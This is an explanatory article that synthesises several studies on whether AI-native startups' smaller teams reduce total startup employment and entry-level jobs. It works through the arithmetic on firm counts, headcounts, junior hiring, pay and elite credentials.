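Total startup jobs may not fall even if each startup employs fewer people, because AI can also lead people to start more companies. Two large American studies suggest that jobs at new firms have roughly made up for the smaller teams. Entry-level jobs are harder to replace this way because AI-native startups have about 36% fewer of them than their peers, and neither study shows that new firms have made up the difference.

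### How many more startups would it take?

Total startup employment $E$ is the number of startups $N$ multiplied by their average headcount $s$:

$$E = N \times s$$

If $s$ falls by 25%, $N$ has to rise by about a third to keep $E$ the same, because $1/0.75 \approx 1.33$. For example, 100 startups with 20 employees each employ 2,000 people, and 133 startups with 15 employees each employ about the same number.

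Keeping the number of entry-level jobs the same would take 57% more startups. An AI-native startup has 75% as many employees as its peers, and its entry-level share is 85% of theirs, so the number of startups would have to rise by a factor of $1/(0.75 \times 0.85) \approx 1.57$. Total employment would then be about 18% higher. Startup employment could therefore grow by 10% while the number of entry-level jobs fell by more than 6%.

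The smaller gap in the PitchBook sample is easier to offset. If startups are 12% smaller and the entry-level share is again 15% lower, replacing all the jobs takes 14% more startups, and replacing the entry-level ones takes 34% more.

These figures assume that every startup becomes AI-native, but only about a third of the Y Combinator sample had the AI tag. If the rest kept their usual size and mix of staff, it would take 9% more startups to replace all the missing jobs and 14% more to replace the entry-level ones.

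Kim and Koning compared companies that already exist, so they can't tell how many more people started companies because of AI. According to HCAMag, they caution that smaller headcounts at individual firms do not necessarily reduce employment across the economy. Besides counting startups, researchers also need to look at employment in the whole industry, because a startup that automates invoicing may take customers from an older software company, which then lays people off.

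### More new firms in industries exposed to AI

In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) compared industries where AI can do more of the work with industries where it can do less. They scored 923 occupations using Anthropic's data on the work tasks people brought to Claude in December 2024, then scored each industry by its mix of occupations. They used a commercial database of American businesses to count the new single-location firms in each industry from 2020 to 2024.

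After 2022, the number of new firms grew over 20% more in industries with above-median exposure than in the others, with a 95% range of about 4% to 47%. The estimate weights every industry equally, whether it gains seven new firms a year or several hundred, so it doesn't measure the increase in the total number of firms. In Census Bureau projections, which use much broader sectors, exposed sectors gained only about 6% more new employers.

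To measure startup size, Bena and colleagues linked 42,537 startups in Crunchbase, a database of innovative companies, to staff profiles from Revelio. The average startup had 4.6 people at the end of the year it was founded. In exposed categories, startups founded in 2023 or 2024 had about one person fewer than if their size had followed the trend in other categories. Bena and colleagues report this gap as "nearly 25%", or 21% after adjusting for category and founding year. It matches Kim and Koning's 25% only by chance, because their figure compares AI startups with other startups, some almost five years old.

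Bena and colleagues used Census records of all employers to study total employment. Jobs at firms up to a year old grew 7.4% more in exposed industries, but the margin of error runs from a 1% fall to a 17% rise, so the growth could be due to chance. Employment at older firms showed no clear change.

The three headline figures are inconsistent. If the number of startups rises by 20% and each is 25% smaller, employment falls by 10% rather than growing by 7.4%. This is probably because the 25% figure covers the startups in Crunchbase, which are mostly technology-focused, while the other two cover new firms of every kind. If there were 20% more of these firms and they employed 7.4% more people in total, the average firm was only about 10% smaller. Employment may well have grown among new firms in general but not among the technology startups most like those Kim and Koning studied.

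### Does the growth include entry-level jobs?

Bena and colleagues did not measure entry-level jobs. They used Revelio's seniority levels to study founders' previous positions, but sorted startups' employees only by occupation. In their conclusion, they stress the value of prior experience and suggest that new graduates may need training programmes.

Combining their result with Kim and Koning's gives a pessimistic case. If new firms had 7.4% more jobs and an entry-level share 15% lower, they would have about 9% fewer entry-level jobs. The real change should be smaller, because many new firms in exposed industries aren't AI-native.

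Pay is indirect evidence. Average monthly earnings at the youngest firms rose by $222, or about 5%, in exposed industries. Bena and colleagues take this as a sign of stronger demand for workers, but the average also rises when a company hires fewer beginners. If beginners earn $3,500 a month, everyone else earns $5,000, and a quarter of staff are beginners, the average is $4,625. Cutting the share of beginners by 15% would raise the average by $56 without giving anyone a raise. A shift as large as the one Kim and Koning found could therefore explain about a quarter of the increase.

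Software developers' share of startup staff rose from 6.6% to 11.3% after generative AI spread, which looks encouraging for programmers. But established companies have cut the number of young people in such jobs. A breakdown by occupation alone doesn't show whether startups are hiring beginners, so they could be hiring experienced developers while beginners still struggle.

### Firms with few or no employees

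Many of the additional firms are very small. The Chinese study *AI as "Co-founder"* found that places with more AI expertise had a surge in new firms after ChatGPT came out. The surge contributed 6% of all firm entry in the country and came entirely from small firms.

Some startups have only a founder. In *Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists*, Kim and Kang (2026) studied more than 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT, and solo founders accounted for a disproportionate part of the increase. A solo founder adds a firm but creates no entry-level jobs unless the business grows.

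Payroll data from more ordinary small businesses show a smaller change. *Leaner Startups, More Founders* (Bowen, 2026), an analysis for the payroll company Gusto, compared businesses in AI-enabled industries a year after they started. Those founded in 2024 had about 6% fewer employees than those founded in 2023. Only about 6% more businesses would offset that, and applications to start one were rising at the same time.

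### Job losses at existing startups

Gupta and colleagues looked at both existing and new startups. They followed 94,789 companies founded between 2018 and 2021, with about 11 employees on average, until August 2025. They measured each startup's exposure to AI by estimating how many of its tasks AI could do, based on the jobs its staff held just before ChatGPT came out.

The study's main finding is that employment fell by about 8% at a fully exposed startup, one where AI could do every task. Hardly any startup comes close to full exposure; the average was 31%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. *Generative AI is changing how startups scale*, an article from UNC Kenan-Flagler, the business school where three of the four researchers work, attributes the 8% to the "most exposed" startups, which makes the typical loss sound larger than it was.

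The paper puts the fall at 3.1% for a startup with median exposure. That figure assumes a median exposure of 40.5%, but the paper's summary statistics give 31%, which would make the fall 2.4%. Either way, the average startup lost only a quarter to a third of one job. Kim and Koning found a much wider gap, perhaps because AI-native startups could avoid hiring people an existing company would have had to let go.

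The losses were mainly among junior staff and people who do hands-on work such as coding, analysis or operations. Employment fell most at startups with technical founders. At full exposure, it fell by about 19% where a founder had a computer science degree, compared with 3% to 5% where the founders were non-technical. Founders who could build with AI themselves seem to have found it easier to manage without junior staff.

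At established companies, junior employment fell because employers hired fewer people. At startups, hiring barely changed, but departures rose to about 25% above their usual rate at full exposure.

Many of these departures look involuntary. Departures followed by at least six months without a new job rose by 11% of the usual departure rate, a little under half of the 25% increase. That is probably why Franklin Qian, one of the researchers, told UNC Kenan-Flagler that about half of displaced workers remain unemployed for up to six months. The effect had weakened by one year. More people also moved to jobs that are less exposed to AI or pay less, but no more people than usual became founders.

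These outcomes come from online profiles, so a gap could mean unemployment, a master's degree or a profile that someone forgot to update. Revelio also estimates salaries from details such as job title, company and location, so a "lower-paying" job is one that usually pays less. A worker who moves to one may not have taken a pay cut.

The timing is another reason for caution, because the fall began within months of ChatGPT's release, which is early for AI to be the cause. Hosseini and Lichtinger found similar timing at the companies they studied. Venture funding was also shrinking then, but Gupta and colleagues got similar results after excluding every startup that had already raised venture capital. They also found no decline at exposed startups before the release, which makes an existing trend a less likely explanation.

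### New startups replaced most of the jobs

Gupta and colleagues measured the effect on total startup employment by comparing markets, each made up of one industry in one state. After ChatGPT came out, markets more exposed to AI gained about 6% more new startups per quarter. These new startups were about 7% smaller than they would otherwise have been, but together they employed about 5% more people. Total startup employment fell by 0.5%, which is indistinguishable from no change.

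The managerial share of startup jobs rose by half a percentage point, which Gupta and colleagues describe as a shift towards senior roles. In their sample, about 57% of staff were managers or above. If that share rose to 57.5% while total employment fell by 0.5%, lower-level employment would have fallen by less than 2%.

Part of this small shift could come from having more founders. If 100 startups each had 11 people, two of them founders, then 1% more startups and 0.5% fewer total jobs would raise founders' share of the workforce from 18.2% to 18.5%. That is about half of the measured shift, assuming founders count as managers, and it would happen even if every startup hired the same mix of employees as before.

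Investors helped create the new startups by making smaller investments in more companies. At venture capital firms that had invested most in exposed markets, the average first investment shrank by about 12% and the number of investments rose by about 8%.

AI-native startups may not free up money in this way. They raise about as much as their peers, but about 20% more per employee, so a given amount of venture capital supports roughly 17% fewer jobs at AI-native startups than at others. Total funding would have to grow to make up for this, and it has grown recently. According to NVCA (2026), the US venture capital trade association, investors put $320 billion into US companies in 2025, 51% more than the year before. AI companies received 65.4% of it, but huge deals for developers such as OpenAI mostly fund computing power and create few entry-level jobs.

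### How the studies fit together

| | Bena and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues | Kim and Koning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they compare | Industries more and less exposed to AI, before and after late 2022 | Startups and markets more and less exposed to AI, before and after ChatGPT | AI startups and other startups of the same industry and cohort |
| Size of startups | New ones nearly 25% smaller | New ones 7% smaller, existing ones 2% to 3% smaller | 25% smaller in Y Combinator, 12% in PitchBook |
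| Number of new firms | 20% more | 6% more | Not measured |
| Total employment | 7% higher at firms up to a year old | Little changed across startups | Not measured |
| Junior jobs | Not measured | Fewer at existing startups | Entry-level share about 15% lower |

All three studies find that startups are smaller. The two that measure total employment find no clear fall in it, and the two that measure seniority find that junior workers fared worse. Together, the results are consistent with a stable number of startup jobs, with fewer of them going to beginners.

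Managers make up a smaller share of staff at AI-native startups, but Gupta and colleagues found that their share rose in exposed markets. This may reflect a difference between new and existing startups. If an existing startup lets two juniors go and keeps their manager, its share of managers rises. A new startup that never hires the juniors may not need the manager either. Bena and colleagues' results support this explanation, since marketing managers and general operations managers were among the occupations that declined most at new startups.

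Bena and colleagues also offer new evidence on whether teams shrink because startups use AI tools or because they sell AI products. They searched websites, job postings and interviews for signs that startups used generative AI internally. Among startups with such signs, average size at founding fell 29%, from 7.56 people before 2022 to 5.35 after it. Among startups whose products depend on generative AI, it fell 17%, from 4.69 to 3.87. These are simple averages, and larger companies leave more evidence online, but the comparison suggests a bigger role for staff's use of AI tools than Kim and Koning's test based on job postings did.

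### Silicon Valley or everywhere else?

Kim and Koning describe AI-native startups as concentrated in Silicon Valley, but Bena and colleagues found that new firms in exposed industries were spreading out geographically. Firm entry rose by about 25% outside the three main venture capital states, California, Massachusetts and New York, and showed no clear change within them. Entry fell in counties that already specialised in an industry.

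The two studies count different kinds of companies. Kim and Koning's startups have investors, and many went through Y Combinator. Most of the new firms in Bena and colleagues' count probably never seek venture capital. A bookkeeper who uses AI to set up a small software business would appear in the second study but not the first.

Both patterns could hold even for the same companies, because one describes where startups are and the other describes how that is changing. If 1,000 startups are in the hubs and 500 elsewhere, a 25% increase elsewhere lowers the hubs' share only from 67% to 62%.

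Jobs may also spread to other states as companies grow. The three states received 64% of venture capital invested in 2022, but 64.3% of the jobs created by venture-backed companies are in other states, according to NVCA (2025). Many of these jobs come from companies opening offices and warehouses or hiring sales teams around the country. An AI-native company that stays at 30 people has little reason to do that, so fewer of its jobs may be outside the hub.

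### How many jobs are at stake?

Companies with venture funding made up 0.2% of American firms between 2018 and 2022 but employed 12.5% of the workforce. These figures come from a Census Bureau report summarised in *Venture Capital and Advanced Technologies Drive US Employment* (2025) by ITIF, a technology policy think tank. They imply that the average venture-funded company has about 60 times as many employees as the average firm. The average American employer has roughly 20 employees, so the average venture-funded company has more than 1,000, and most of the 12.5% must work at companies that stopped being small startups long ago.

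The 94,789 young startups that Gupta and colleagues followed had about a million employees in total, less than 1% of the roughly 160 million Americans with jobs.

The shortage of entry-level jobs is smaller still. If a third of those startups were AI-native, and each had 36% fewer entry-level workers than an ordinary startup of 11 people, about 34,000 jobs would be missing. For scale, HCAMag's list of job cuts at companies adopting AI includes Amazon's announced cuts of up to 30,000 corporate positions, Salesforce's cut of 4,000 customer support jobs, and Block's reduction from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Companies may credit AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

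Many entry-level jobs would disappear if mature companies adopted the staffing of AI-native startups. About 20 million people work at companies that have had venture funding. If the entry-level share at those companies fell by four percentage points and total employment stayed the same, they would have 800,000 fewer entry-level jobs. Today's AI-native startups therefore matter to young workers mostly because larger employers might copy them.

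### Do elite credentials matter more now?

Kim and Koning found that staff at AI-native startups come more often from prestigious universities and employers than staff at other startups. The Next Web took this as a sign that AI is concentrating opportunity, but the comparison covers only one point in time, so it doesn't show whether access is narrowing, widening or staying the same.

The share of startup jobs held by people without elite backgrounds would fall somewhat if AI-native startups kept their hiring habits and became more common. They made up 15.6% of the startups that Bena and colleagues could classify, but 42.8% of those founded since 2023. For example, if 40% of staff at AI-native startups and 30% at the others had elite backgrounds, an increase in the AI-native share of employment from 15% to 43% would raise the overall proportion with elite backgrounds only from 31.5% to 34.3%.

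A shortage of entry-level jobs could hurt people who didn't attend top universities more. If 100 junior jobs became 64, and 30 graduates of top universities got one in either case, the number left for everyone else would fall from 70 to 34, or by more than half, even if employers' preferences didn't change. Hosseini and Lichtinger's results fit this only partly, because junior employment at companies that adopted AI fell most among graduates of mid-ranked universities and less among graduates of the least prestigious ones.

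Age and experience may matter more than the name of the university. Burleigh cites an analysis by Pave, which sells software for managing pay, showing that the share of staff aged 21 to 25 at large public technology companies fell from 15% in January 2023 to 6.8% in August 2025. The average age rose from 34.3 to 39.4. If nobody had joined or left, it would have risen by only about 2.6 years, so some of the change may come from different companies entering Pave's data. Even so, halving the share of young workers is a bigger change than most plausible shifts in where they studied.

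Starting a company has become easier for people without the usual credentials. Bena and colleagues report that after 2022, founders in exposed industries were less likely to have been managers and had slightly less education than before, relative to founders elsewhere. They had been paid no less in their previous jobs, which suggests they weren't weaker candidates. The proportion of men did not change.

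Funding and success have not spread as widely as launches. *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that generative AI increased launches most among founders without managerial experience or education, but improved the chances of getting venture capital most for founders with technical backgrounds. Kim and Kang found that teams still dominated the top of Product Hunt's rankings despite the increase in solo founders.

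Founding a company is also a poor substitute for a first job. The founders in Bena and colleagues' sample had worked for about 15 years on average, and many were using what they had learned about an occupation as employees. A graduate who can't find a first job can build a product with AI, but may not know which problems customers would pay to have solved.

The evidence of an elite advantage among employees doesn't separate juniors from senior staff. Kim and Koning's results on education and former employers describe whole teams, and more than three-quarters of the people on an AI-native team are above entry level. A few senior engineers from Google and Stanford could account for the difference even if the startup's juniors came from the same universities as juniors elsewhere.
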